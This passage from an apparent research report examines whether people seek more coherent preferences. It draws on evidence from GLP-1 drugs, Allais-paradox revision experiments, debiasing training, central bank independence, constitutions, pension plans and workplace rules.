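GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, have a stronger effect on appetite. They imitate a gut hormone that signals fullness to the brain. Blundell and colleagues (2017) gave semaglutide to 30 people with obesity for twelve weeks. They ate about 24 percent less than on a placebo, with less hunger and fewer cravings. Suppose eating cake gives a dieter 6 units of pleasure now and 8 units of regret tomorrow. With a β of one half, the regret counts as 4, so she eats the cake. If the drug halves the pleasure to 3,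 she refuses without a struggle.

The drug has made her consistent about cake by making her want it less. This change to her preferences is self-modification, and perhaps the closest people have come to an effective form of it. But the drug has not necessarily changed her β. She may still put off her tax return, and she would still reverse her plan if a cake were tempting enough.

If the weak-means explanation is right, demand should rise sharply when a method like this arrives, and it did. Saxon and colleagues (2019) examined the records of 2.2 million American adults who were eligible for the older, weaker weight-loss drugs between 2009 and 2015, and found that only 1.3 percent had filled a prescription. In Gallup's surveys, the share of all American adults who had taken an injectable GLP-1 drug to lose weight rose from 5.8 percent in early 2024 to 12.4 percent in 2025. The two studies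 cover different populations, and advertising, supply and insurance changed as well as effectiveness. Even so, the difference is too large for it to be likely that people with a conflict about eating were content to leave it alone. None of these sources connects the drugs with a drive toward rationality, and that inference is new to this report.

A simpler explanation for GLP-1 sales is that people want to be healthier or thinner and don't care about consistency. A drug that burned off the extra calories but left the craving intact would probably sell just as well. GLP-1 sales, like the demand for commitment devices, therefore cannot show that people want coherence for its own sake. But a dieter whose appetite defeats her plans has the practical reason to change that Omohundro's argument relies on.

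Many users also stop taking the drugs. Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Discontinuation and Reinitiation of Dual-Labeled GLP-1 Receptor Agonists*, followed about 125,000 American adults with overweight or obesity who had started a GLP-1 drug. Within a year, 65 percent of those without diabetes and 47 percent of those with it had stopped. Their appetite then returns. West and colleagues (2026), in *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management*, combined 37 studies of weight-loss drugs and found that people who stopped regained about 0.4 kilograms a month on average, fast enough to return to their starting weight in under two years.

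The limited-worth explanation fits someone who stops because the remaining benefit no longer justifies the nausea or the price. But more than a third of the people without diabetes who stopped had started again within a year, so many of them were evidently unhappy with the result. For them the drug was still a weak means of change in an important respect, because its effect lasted only as long as they could pay for it and tolerate it.

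The weak-means explanation also predicts that people who fix one flaw will go on to work on the next. There is little evidence on this so far. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave 48 people semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Semaglutide reduced their craving and how much they drank on the days they drank, but not how many days they drank. The participants had not been seeking treatment for their drinking, so the trial cannot show how many drinkers would ask for such a drug if it worked.

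## Rationality training and revising one's own choices

Some inconsistencies in people's preferences go unnoticed until someone points them out, unlike the conflict that a smoker who wants to quit feels every day. These unnoticed inconsistencies are useful evidence about the drive toward rationality, because removing one often doesn't improve health, save money or relieve a craving. If people still want to remove an inconsistency once they have seen it, they must value coherence for more than the other goals it serves.

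### The Allais pairs

The best-known example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who presented it to his colleagues in the early 1950s. A person chooses between two gambles, A and B, and then between two others, C and D. The prize in each gamble depends on which of 100 numbered tickets she draws.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
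| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A makes them rich for certain and B has a small chance of paying nothing. They also choose D over C because a 10 percent chance feels much like an 11 percent chance, and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million.

An expected-utility maximizer cannot make both choices. If *u*(5), *u*(1) and *u*(0) are the values of winning $5 million, $1 million and nothing, choosing A over B means that

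*u*(1) > 0.10 × *u*(5) + 0.89 × *u*(1) + 0.01 × *u*(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × *u*(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 × *u*(1) > 0.10 × *u*(5) + 0.01 × *u*(0)

Choosing D over C means that

0.10 × *u*(5) + 0.90 × *u*(0) > 0.11 × *u*(1) + 0.89 × *u*(0)

Subtracting 0.89 × *u*(0) from both sides gives the first result with the inequality reversed. No set of values can satisfy both.

The conflict comes from the last column of the table, where tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D. Weber points out in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* that the second pair is the first with a shared 89 percent chance of $1 million removed, which should make no difference to the choice. With that column covered, the two pairs are identical.

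The American statistician Leonard Savage, whose own theory ruled out this pattern, chose A and D when Allais first asked him. He later set out the prizes by ticket, saw the conflict and switched from D to C. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, quote him as saying he had "corrected an error". Allais disagreed, because he thought it can be reasonable to accept a lower expected prize in return for certainty. Savage also had a theory to defend, which gave him more reason than most people to change his mind.

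### Arguing with people about their choices

In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon tried a similar exercise with business executives. He gave them problems designed to make them break the standard rules of decision theory, talked through the conflicts with them and let them change their answers. Many did, but some may have given way to an expert out of politeness. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) also criticizes the studies of this period for their small samples and weak or no financial incentives.

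In a 1974 experiment, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had people who made the usual Allais choices read an argument for Savage's position, and people who had chosen consistently read one for Allais's. Few changed their answers, and the Allais pattern remained the most common. However, the experiment had only 29 participants, and the prizes were imaginary.

A more recent repetition at the University of Osnabrück had 147 participants and used real but much smaller prizes. At first, 60 participants broke Savage's principle and 87 followed it. After reading the argument against their own choices, 32 of the 60 switched to following the principle and 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it. The number who broke it rose from 60 to 61.

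Savage's argument persuaded 53 percent of its readers to switch, and Allais's persuaded 38 percent, but more people had begun on Savage's side and so could switch away from it. If people kept switching at these rates, about 42 percent would still break the principle however often they repeated the exercise.

The two arguments did shift the inconsistent choices toward Allais's. Before reading them, about as many people had made the reverse choices as had made his. Afterwards, 50 people made the Allais choices and only 11 made the reverse ones. People seem willing to correct an inconsistency when nobody has given them a reason for it, but to keep or even adopt one that comes with a good reason.

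### Choosing rules, then breaking them

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted to know whether people break the rules of rational choice by mistake. They first asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which general rules they wanted their choices to follow. There were six standard rules:

- Consistency: make the same choice when the same question comes up again.
- Transitivity: someone who chooses X over Y and Y over Z should choose X over Z.
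- Irrelevant alternatives: an option that is best among three is still best when one of the other two is no longer available.
- Dominance: choose the gamble that offers a better chance of winning more than any given amount.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which of the two one chooses.
- Branch independence: if two gambles share a possible prize with the same probability, replacing it with another shared prize should not change the choice.

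The Allais choices break both of the last two rules.

Nielsen and Rehbeck explained each rule with coloured circles, without saying which gambles it would apply to. Participants could let the rule determine a later choice or make that choice themselves. To test whether people simply liked rules, the researchers also offered the opposite of each one, such as choosing Z over X after choosing X over Y and Y over Z. On average, about 85 percent of participants selected each standard rule, and about 11 percent selected each opposite. In their appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 39 percent of participants selected all six standard rules and none of the opposites.

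Participants then made 33 choices between gambles with prizes of up to $30. People who had selected a rule broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had selected. In one example, someone had selected the rule about irrelevant alternatives. She chose a 20 percent chance of $10 when the other options were a 40 percent chance of $6 and a 20 percent chance of $7. Without the $7 option, she chose the 40 percent chance of $6. She could now change either choice, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

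The table gives the percentage of conflicts that ended in each way. The last column shows how often people changed their choices to fit an opposite rule that they had selected and then broken.

| Rule | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed the choice | Changed the choice to fit the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 37 | 13 | 47 | 20 |
| Consistency | 13 | 0 | 79 | 43 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 19 | 2 | 78 | 14 |
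| Transitivity | 17 | 5 | 66 | 0 |
| Branch independence | 41 | 0 | 55 | 25 |
| Independence | 47 | 16 | 34 | 24 |
| Dominance | 49 | 21 | 29 | 44 |

In the remaining cases, people changed both the rule and the choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

When people resolved a conflict between a choice and a rule, they usually changed the choice to follow the rule, which supports Savage's view that the original choice was a mistake. This is evidence against the no-drive explanation, because these people gained nothing from the change except agreement between their choices and a rule. But they left more than a third of the conflicts in place, even though the screen showed both sides and they could have removed each conflict with a few clicks.

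Tiredness may explain some of this. Participants left 31 percent of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced one about a given rule and 40 percent the last time, although that difference could be due to chance. In another version, people had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of leaving it to a rule. They selected more rules and so faced more conflicts, and the share they left unresolved rose from 33 to 65 percent, an increase that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

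This fits the limited-worth explanation well. In the example above, the first gamble pays $2 on average and the second $2.40, and the choice affects the participant's earnings only if the experimenters happen to pick it for payment. Someone who has already answered dozens of such questions has little reason to think hard about a few cents.

The weak-means explanation may also apply, since people seldom revised choices that broke independence or dominance, both of which the experiment stated in terms of mixtures of gambles. Dominance was the most popular rule, selected by 90 percent, but people left about half of their conflicts with it in place. They may have liked the rule without being able to see how it applied to the gambles.

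### Mistakes or reasons

Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the part about independence online with 500 participants, and the results supported their view much less. People who had broken the rule changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of cases, dropped the rule in 24 percent and left the conflict in place in 40 percent. People who had selected the opposite of independence behaved almost identically, also changing their choices in 31 percent of cases. For this rule, revision may show a general willingness to go along with whatever rule one has selected.

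The same experiment included a test of cognitive reflection, in which each problem has a tempting wrong answer. People who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to change them to violate it, while people who scored above average did each about equally often. If the drive toward rationality grows with ability, one might expect the higher scorers to favor independence more. But the differences in score are small compared with the differences in ability that Omohundro had in mind, and a correlation across people cannot show how any one person would change with more ability.

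Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original laboratory data one rule at a time. They found that people were reliably more likely to revise toward the standard rule than toward its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. They then repeated the irrelevant alternatives part of the experiment online with 451 new participants and confirmed the original findings, though the effects were smaller. They suggest that people have trouble recognizing when they have broken the more complicated rules.

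The lack of a reliable difference does not mean much for some of the other rules, because so few people had selected the opposite rules. The comparison for consistency, for example, rests on only seven violations of the opposite rule. People corrected 79 percent of their violations of consistency itself, which suggests that they did mind them.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, make a more basic criticism. They argue that the standard rules look attractive next to absurd opposites, and that abstract circles hide the reasons someone might have to break a rule. In their own experiment in Bonn, they left out the opposites and showed 237 participants how the prizes of the two gambles lined up. One pair looked like this:

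| Gamble | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20 percent chance of €30. The first also offers a 42 percent chance of €9, compared with 38 percent for the second, so the first is better by the rule of dominance. But someone who takes the first has a 20 percent chance of getting nothing and seeing that the second would have paid €30. A person who expects to feel bitter regret in that case may choose the second gamble, even though it pays 36 cents less on average.

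With these changes, the rules were less popular. On average, 61 percent of participants selected each one. Only 40 percent selected branch independence, which the Allais choices violate, compared with 82 percent in Ohio.

Herweg and colleagues let people revise all their decisions, whether or not those decisions conflicted. They counted a violation of a rule as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if the person kept their choices and rejected the rule. About 70 percent of the violations that fit either definition were intentional. They could also classify about half of the participants. Of these, 24 percent never broke a rule, 24 percent did so only by mistake, and 52 percent did so intentionally.

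Intentional violations are evidence that people reject a rule, as the no-drive explanation predicts, but this method probably overstates how common they are. It counts a violation as intentional if the person had not selected the rule and changed nothing after breaking it, even if she was bored or had not understood the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method is biased in the other direction because they offered revisions only to people who had already said they wanted the rule. The true share of violations that are mistakes probably lies between the two results and depends on the rule.

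### Why more coherent rather than less?

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has raised a puzzle about why anyone should make their preferences more coherent. The usual argument is the money pump, as in Omohundro's example of a traveller who pays to go around a circle of cities and ends up where she started, with less money. But the traveller wanted to make each trip, and she may see three improvements, each worth its price. Grace asks why she should change her preferences because of the loss at the end, rather than carry on because of the three improvements.

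Grace's second example makes the problem worse. Suppose a person values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2. She will buy an apple for $2 and then sell it for $1, which leaves her with a dollar less, though neither trade makes her worse off by her own standards. By repeating or reversing these trades, she could get from any sum of money to any other, so in effect she is indifferent between all of them. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to her, it is also worth both one apple and two, so her valuation of bread is inconsistent too. She can say that it would be better to become more coherent, but from the same preferences she can equally say that it would be better to become less so. Grace is not certain that every inconsistency must spread this far.

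One possible answer is that people are more confident of some preferences than of others. The woman with the apples can ignore the individual swaps and compare where she started with where she finished. Nearly everyone would rather have the extra dollar, and is surer of that than of the exact price of an apple, so she has a reason to change the price. But a mind that was equally sure of all its preferences would have no reason to revise one rather than another.

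People's preferences about rules also tend to favor consistency. In Ohio, 83 percent of participants wanted their choices to be transitive, and 11 percent wanted the opposite. Someone who wants transitive choices has a reason to remove cycles from her choices, regardless of how good each trade looked. But this reason comes from a further preference that most people happen to have, and logic alone would not supply that preference to a mind that lacked it.

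Grace nevertheless suspects that real people drift toward coherence over time. The evidence on revision partly supports her. According to Herweg and colleagues, studies that let people reconsider earlier choices without teaching them any rules have mostly found that their choices move closer to expected utility. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues showed people the same savings decision in different forms and pointed out that their answers differed. On average, people revised their answers toward consistency.

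But not everyone changes their choices, and those who do, do not always move toward expected utility. At Osnabrück, people who heard arguments for both sides moved in both directions in equal numbers. Participants in most of these experiments also had only about an hour to reconsider, whereas Grace presumably had years in mind. Longer studies would not easily settle the question either. Nitsch (2022) found that common measures of the rationality of a person's choices had low reliability in eight datasets with over 1,600 participants, so a rise in someone's score from one year to the next may easily be noise.

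### Training judgment

In these experiments, the researchers pointed out the conflict. In ordinary life people have to notice their own errors, and rationality training tries to teach them how. Most of it aims at accurate judgment more than at coherence. Someone in a desert who gives rain a 90 percent chance and dry weather a 10 percent chance every day is coherent, but she needs to know more about the climate to forecast accurately.

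In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested short training programmes. Participants played a computer game or watched a video about three common biases, including confirmation bias, the habit of looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes. The games, which gave people practice and personal feedback, reduced each group's errors by at least 32 percent immediately and 24 percent two months later. The videos reduced them by about 19 percent at both times. These are large effects for a single session, but the researchers measured them with test questions about the same biases, which people may have learned to recognize.

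Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge therefore looked for an effect where nothing would remind people of the training. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), they gave a game about confirmation bias to 290 graduate students, who also solved a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Because of their course schedules, some students played the game before the case and others after it. Those who played it first were less likely to choose the inferior solution that the most obvious evidence seemed to support. The skill had carried over to a different kind of problem, though this was still a classroom exercise.

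Forecasting tests rationality training against real events. The Good Judgment Project was a research team that competed in a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community. Its volunteers predicted events such as elections and military conflicts, and some of them, chosen at random, first took a training module of less than an hour. Welton Chang and colleagues report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that the module improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in each year. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so a lower score is better. If an untrained forecaster averaged 0.30, a trained one would average about 0.27 or 0.28. The study did not examine whether better forecasters made better decisions in their own lives.

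People can also lose an inconsistency through experience, without being taught. The endowment effect is the tendency to value something more because one owns it. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003), John List gave people at a sports memorabilia show one of two items of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. Without an endowment effect, about half should have swapped. Close to half of the professional dealers did, but fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors did. Visitors who traded often behaved much like the dealers.

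List's result is the closest of these to a life outcome, because dealers make their living from trades like this. It also agrees with Omohundro's claim that markets gradually remove the flaws that cost traders money. But the dealers came to the show to do business, and any gain in coherence was a by-product. A visitor who swaps cards once a year loses little by being too fond of the ones he has, so the limited-worth explanation can account for both groups.

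### Training for life

The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit organization in California, set out to improve people's lives directly. Its workshops last several days and teach techniques for planning, changing habits and questioning one's own beliefs. The center surveyed participants before a workshop and again about a year later, and reported improvements in measures such as life satisfaction. However, the survey had no control group, and the participants rated themselves. People often sign up for such workshops when they are dissatisfied and ready for a change, so some would have been happier a year later anyway.

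The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had already questioned the value of such training in *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* (2009), an essay on LessWrong. He accepted that ordinary good sense is very useful, but doubted that people gain much more by studying formal probability, decision theory and the literature on biases. Many of the forum's readers had studied these subjects, but he found few practical successes that they owed to it. They mostly reported clearer thinking. He suggested that one obstacle was weakness of will, since people often know what they should do and still don't do it.

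Some who replied thought it was too early to judge. They argued that hardly anyone had practised the techniques systematically, so the readers' modest results showed only that reading about rationality achieves little. That was a reasonable answer in 2009. The later experiments support it for tests and forecasts, but they do not refute Alexander, whose claim was about success in life. His point about weakness of will also resembles what happened in Ohio, where people chose a rule and then broke it as often as everyone else.

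None of these studies shows that many people seek such training on their own. Morewedge's participants had joined a study, Sellier's students received the training in their courses, and Chang's forecasters had volunteered for a tournament. Only the workshop participants had sought it out, and people willing to spend several days learning to reason better are unusual. Low demand would be expected if people had no drive toward rationality, but also if they overlooked their own biases, as many overlook their own present bias. Morewedge and colleagues included this blind spot among the errors they tried to correct.

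## Institutions that bind the people who make them

People can abandon a training course, a personal rule or a promise to themselves whenever they like, but they need somebody else's permission to set aside an institution's rules. An employee who would rather start work at noon has to persuade her manager, and a finance minister who wants lower interest rates may have to persuade the central bank. The employee can still resign, and the minister can ask parliament to change the law, but both take time, and the temptation may pass first.

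Institutions are also much easier to inspect and rewrite than minds. Anyone can read a statute or a pension contract, compare it with others and redraft the clause that causes trouble. If the weak-means explanation is right, people should do better with institutions than with willpower.

### Why a government might give up control of money

Governments abandon their plans too, and not always out of weakness. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But everyone knows that once the houses exist, dams will be worth the cost and the government will provide them. So people build the houses, and the government builds the dams. Patents create a similar temptation. The promise of a patent encourages invention, but once a product exists,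 the public would gain from letting anyone copy it.

The best-known case is inflation, which Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reduce to a few lines of algebra. Unexpected inflation can raise employment for a while, and it also shrinks the real value of the government's debt. American public debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, so each point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. Inflation is also harmful, and the harm grows faster than the inflation rate. In the simplest version of the model, the policymaker's loss in a given year is

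Loss = ½π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation the public expected, and *b* is the gain from each point of surprise. A policymaker who is free to choose takes the public's expectations as given. Another point of inflation brings her *b* and costs her about π, so she raises inflation until π equals *b*. If *b* is 4, she chooses 4 percent. But the public can work this out and expects 4 percent, so there is no surprise and no gain.

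| Situation | Public expects | Policymaker chooses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 4% | 4% | 8 |
| Binding rule of zero inflation | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Broken promise of zero inflation | 0% | 4% | −8 |

The binding rule is better than free choice, but a promise to follow it is not enough. If the public believed the promise, the policymaker could gain 8 by breaking it.

Concern for her reputation can partly bind her. Barro and Gordon suppose that after a broken promise the public expects 4 percent inflation for one year and then trusts her again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation therefore gains her 8 this year and loses her 8 next year, so she will break it if she gives next year even slightly less weight. But she can keep a less ambitious promise. If next year counts 60 percent as much as this year, she can credibly promise 1 percent, because breaking that promise would gain her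 4.5 now and lose her 7.5 next year, which is equivalent to losing 4.5 now. If next year counts 90 percent as much, she can promise about 0.2 percent. Ainslie's personal rules work in the same way, since people keep them for fear of losing confidence in their own later behaviour. In both cases, the people who care least about the future most need the rule and are least able to keep it.

Unlike the exerciser who skips Monday's session, this policymaker has no present bias. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even if she has one fixed goal and takes all the later effects of each decision into account. Her best choice changes because other people have already acted on what they expected her to do. An expected-utility maximizer would have the same problem, so becoming fully coherent would not remove it. Her reason for binding herself resembles the exception Omohundro allowed for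 making threats credible. A government that gives up control of money therefore shows that goal-seekers will restrict themselves when doing so serves their goals, but not that they want to repair incoherent preferences. Real governments may also have a present bias, especially before an election, and the same restriction then helps with both problems.

### Independent central banks

Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules, such as constant growth of the money supply, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke them. They suggested that Congress might pass such rules with a two-year delay before the rules took effect, which would make surprises almost impossible. Most countries instead gave control of monetary policy to a central bank whose officials do not face elections, and made it hard for ministers to dismiss those officials or give them orders. This looser arrangement leaves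 the officials free to respond to a crisis. Governments accepted less commitment than the simple model recommends, as the limited-worth explanation would predict if flexibility is valuable.

Romelli (2025) measures central bank independence with 42 questions about matters such as the governor's position and the bank's lending to the government. His data cover 155 countries from 1923 to 2023. More than 370 of the 2,490 changes to central bank law in that period altered the bank's independence. In *Central bank independence*, Eijffinger and de Haan (2026) write that independence has increased considerably in almost all countries. They cite a count of reforms after 2016 in which 35 increased independence and 7 reduced it, but also work by Garriga that found numerous reductions over the past two decades.

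These laws seem to lower inflation, but slowly. *Long Run Inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) found a much larger effect in the long run than in the short run. It also found that the long-run effect is larger in developing countries, contrary to most earlier work, and that inflation becomes less persistent after a reform. A European Central Bank study, described in Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), measured credibility by how close inflation came to the official target. An average reform raised credibility by a modest 6 percent after ten years. The European Central Bank is not a neutral judge of whether these laws work.

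The pattern across countries partly fits the theory. Crowdfund Insider's *ECB Official Argues For Central Bank Independence* quotes the finding that reforms have the greatest effect in democracies, in countries with flexible exchange rates and in those without formal monetary targets. Elected politicians benefit from a temporary rise in employment. A fixed exchange rate or a formal target may already restrain them, which leaves less for an independent bank to do.

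It is hard to show that central bank independence laws cause low inflation. A country whose voters hate inflation may both pass such a law and keep prices stable for other reasons. Researchers have methods for separating the law's effect from that of voters' attitudes, but Capital Economics' *How crucial is central bank independence?* (2025) concludes that the evidence has often been overstated, and that even complete independence cannot guarantee low inflation.

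The consultancy later reissued that analysis because of a criminal investigation into Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve. President Trump had spent much of 2025 demanding lower interest rates and tried to fire Lisa Cook, a member of the Fed's board. In January 2026, Powell disclosed the investigation, which formally concerned his testimony about building renovations. He said the real reason was the Fed's refusal to set rates as the president wished. Capital Economics expects sustained political interference to do damage, even if financial markets don't react for a while.

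None of this pressure required a change in the law, so an index of legal independence would not have shown it. A government can also wait for a governor's term to end and appoint someone more obliging. For this reason, *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) looks at changes of governor instead of changes of law. An independent central bank is therefore a weaker restraint than Ulysses's rope, because the government that created the restraint can still loosen it.

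### Constitutions

A constitution is a more ambitious attempt at the same thing. It may require a two-thirds majority for some decisions, impose a delay on others, or let a court overturn laws passed by parliament. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster treated these devices as a society's way of binding itself, much as Ulysses did. A calm assembly foresees that later majorities will be angry or frightened, and it makes their worst decisions harder to carry out. Elster already saw the difficulty that each generation would like to bind its successors without being bound by its predecessors.

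Elster had largely changed his mind by the time of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip with the objection that people in politics try to bind only others. Elster thought this slightly too strong but mostly right. People who write a constitution usually want to restrain their opponents or citizens not yet born. For example, the American Constitution of 1787 stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment of that clause until then. The delegates who insisted on it did so because they expected a majority from other states to vote against them, not because they worried about their own weakness of will.

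Elster also doubted that a society can bind itself even if it wants to. A person can ask a friend to enforce a commitment, but a society has nobody outside it to do this apart from international organizations, so people can undo a constitution if enough of them want to.

Kydland and Prescott describe a case in which a ruling group really might restrict itself. Suppose workers control the government and could seize the wealth of capitalists. If the capitalists expect this, they will save and invest little, and wages will stay low. The workers may therefore prefer a constitution that takes away their power to seize wealth. This is the inflation problem again, with investment in place of prices. The workers bind themselves because the capitalists will respond by investing more, and the workers' own preferences need not conflict for this to make sense.

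Constitutions are difficult to use as evidence about a drive toward rationality. A country's policy may become steadier because one faction has restricted what another can do, without anyone's preferences becoming more coherent. Even on the most favourable reading, in which a calm majority binds a later, frightened one, the two majorities consist of different people. When an individual binds herself, the same person makes the constraint and later lives under it.

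### Saving more, starting later

Pension plans bind the person who agrees to them, so they are closer to the individual cases. In *Save More Tomorrow* (2004), Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi describe a plan they designed for employees who say they should save more but do not. The employee agrees in advance to put part of each future pay rise into her retirement account, and she can leave the plan at any time.

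The design deals with several obstacles to saving. When she signs, both the sacrifice and the benefit are in the future, so present bias does not affect her choice. Her take-home pay never drops because the contributions come out of pay rises. Once she has joined, she has to act to leave, so the inertia that used to prevent her from saving now keeps her in the plan.

At the first company to try it, a financial consultant first advised most employees to raise their contributions immediately. Of the 286 who talked to him, 79 agreed. He offered the new plan to the other 207, and 162 (78 percent) joined. Four in five of those were still in the plan after their fourth pay rise, and over 40 months their average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay. Those who had taken the original advice ended up saving only about 9 percent. Employees were not randomly assigned to the plan, so some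 of the increase might have happened anyway, but it is hard to believe that most of it would have.

The employees who joined the plan had just turned down an immediate increase, but they accepted a larger one as soon as someone arranged it in a form they could carry out. This is some of the best evidence for the weak-means explanation. Take-up was also far higher than the 28 percent for the locked savings account in the Philippines, though that comparison favours the plan because people could leave it whenever they liked.

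Under automatic enrolment, the employer puts every new employee in the pension plan without asking for agreement, and anyone who objects can opt out. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that this raised participation at one American company from under half of new employees to 86 percent. Many of them stayed at the low contribution rate the company had picked. Because employees who do nothing are enrolled, high participation reveals little about what they want.

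Its long-run effect is also smaller than those figures suggest. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues tracked savings in nine American pension plans, including what happened after people changed jobs. Employees often leave before they have a full right to their employer's contributions, and many withdraw much of their savings when they go. After accounting for this, automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6 percent of income. Automatic increases in the contribution rate, which resemble Save More Tomorrow but apply to everyone who does not opt out, added another 0.3 percent. Only 40 percent of employees accepted the first increase.

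A pension plan protects people's savings fairly well until they change jobs, when they can withdraw the money. Some may need it to pay the rent while they look for work, which would be a sensible reason to withdraw it. Others may simply want to spend it. We cannot tell from the withdrawals alone which reason people had, so the withdrawals fit the limited-worth explanation about as well as the weak-means one.

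### Restriction without a request

Employers also set working hours, deadlines and progress reviews, and colleges check attendance and block wireless internet in classrooms. Laibson calls this private paternalism, meaning that a private organization advances people's interests by limiting their freedom. He finds it puzzling that these organizations rarely advertise it. Colleges could attract students who know about their own present bias by promising to make them work, and organizations should profit by exploiting people who are unaware of theirs, as some gyms and credit card companies do.

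A scaled version of his example shows what a worker gains from the restriction. A full day's effort causes her 4 units of discomfort and brings pay worth 8 units the next day. Half the effort causes 1 unit of discomfort and brings pay worth 4. In advance, she prefers full effort, for a net gain of 4 instead of 3. But if her β is one half, she counts the next day's pay at half its value on the day itself. Full effort is then worth 4 − 4 = 0 to her and half effort is worth 2 − 1 = 1, so she slacks. An employer who punishes half effort can make her work fully and pay her for it.

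If she is naive, she will not look for such an employer. Laibson's answer is that she may still end up with one, because people often choose jobs by asking how current employees are doing or by reading ratings, without predicting their own behaviour. People looking back on a job give no extra weight to the effort, so firms that make their workers productive earn better reputations. Workers join because of the reputation and discover the deadlines later, when changing jobs is too much trouble just to avoid one unpleasant afternoon. The arrangement suits someone with present bias because she can leave over the course of years but is still held to her work from hour to hour.

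Laibson quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who argued that factory workers in the Industrial Revolution "effectively hired the capitalists to discipline and coerce them". Workers who had no other way to feed their families might not have described it as hiring. Employers also have their own reasons for deadlines and fixed hours, since they need people to finish work that colleagues are waiting for. Laibson's model explains familiar practices, but he does not test it against these other explanations.

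Laibson acknowledges its limits. No firm supervises people at home, so the same worker would still slack off there. He says his wife is good at making him switch off his devices, but he goes to McDonald's when she isn't there. Reputation also works badly when the consequences are decades away. A coal miner may praise a job that will ruin his lungs, and a young employee cannot yet know whether her pension will be adequate. In such cases, Laibson sees a possible role for government, which already forces people to save through social security.

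If private paternalism is as common as he thinks, much of the consistency in people's working lives comes from rules they did not seek. Someone who arrives at nine every morning for thirty years may look disciplined, but she may have accepted the job only for the salary, in which case her punctuality is not evidence of a motive to become consistent. She could also have that motive and never buy a commitment device, because her employer may already have dealt with the conflicts that troubled her most.

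### When a firm exploits someone into consistency

*Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) describes a stranger way to reach a similar result. In the model, a naive customer lets a firm manage her income over many years. Each year the contract lets her either spend very little now and a lot later, or spend more now and less later. She always expects to choose the first option next year, but when the time comes she always chooses the second. Each time, she postpones the sacrifice by a year, until the last year, when she no longer can. Her spending is therefore steady until the end and then drops.

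Suppose she earns 1 a year for three years, β is one half, there is no interest, and her well-being each year is the square root of what she spends.

| Person | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, managing her own money | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Naive, with the contract | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Sophisticated, with a binding contract | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No present bias | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Over three years, the naive customer loses about 3.8 percent of the total well-being she could have had without present bias. Over forty years, she would lose only about 0.3 percent, because one bad year matters less among forty. The sophisticated customer does worse. Her contract binds her from the second year on but, like the exerciser who rewrote her preferences, she exempts the year in which she signs it.

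In the model, the benefit survives even if customers can leave, because firms can collect more in the early years than they pay out, so a customer who left would lose money. The benefit disappears if customers can deal with several firms at once, as they can with credit cards, because they can then borrow from one firm to escape the restrictions of another. It also disappears if firms cannot tell how strong a customer's present bias is, or if the contract concerns effort instead of spending. With effort, the firm offers a schedule that puts all the remaining work into the next period, and the customer keeps postponing part of it. Laibson's employers avoid this outcome because their workers judge a job by other people's experience, whereas Gottlieb and Zhang's customers trust their own forecasts.

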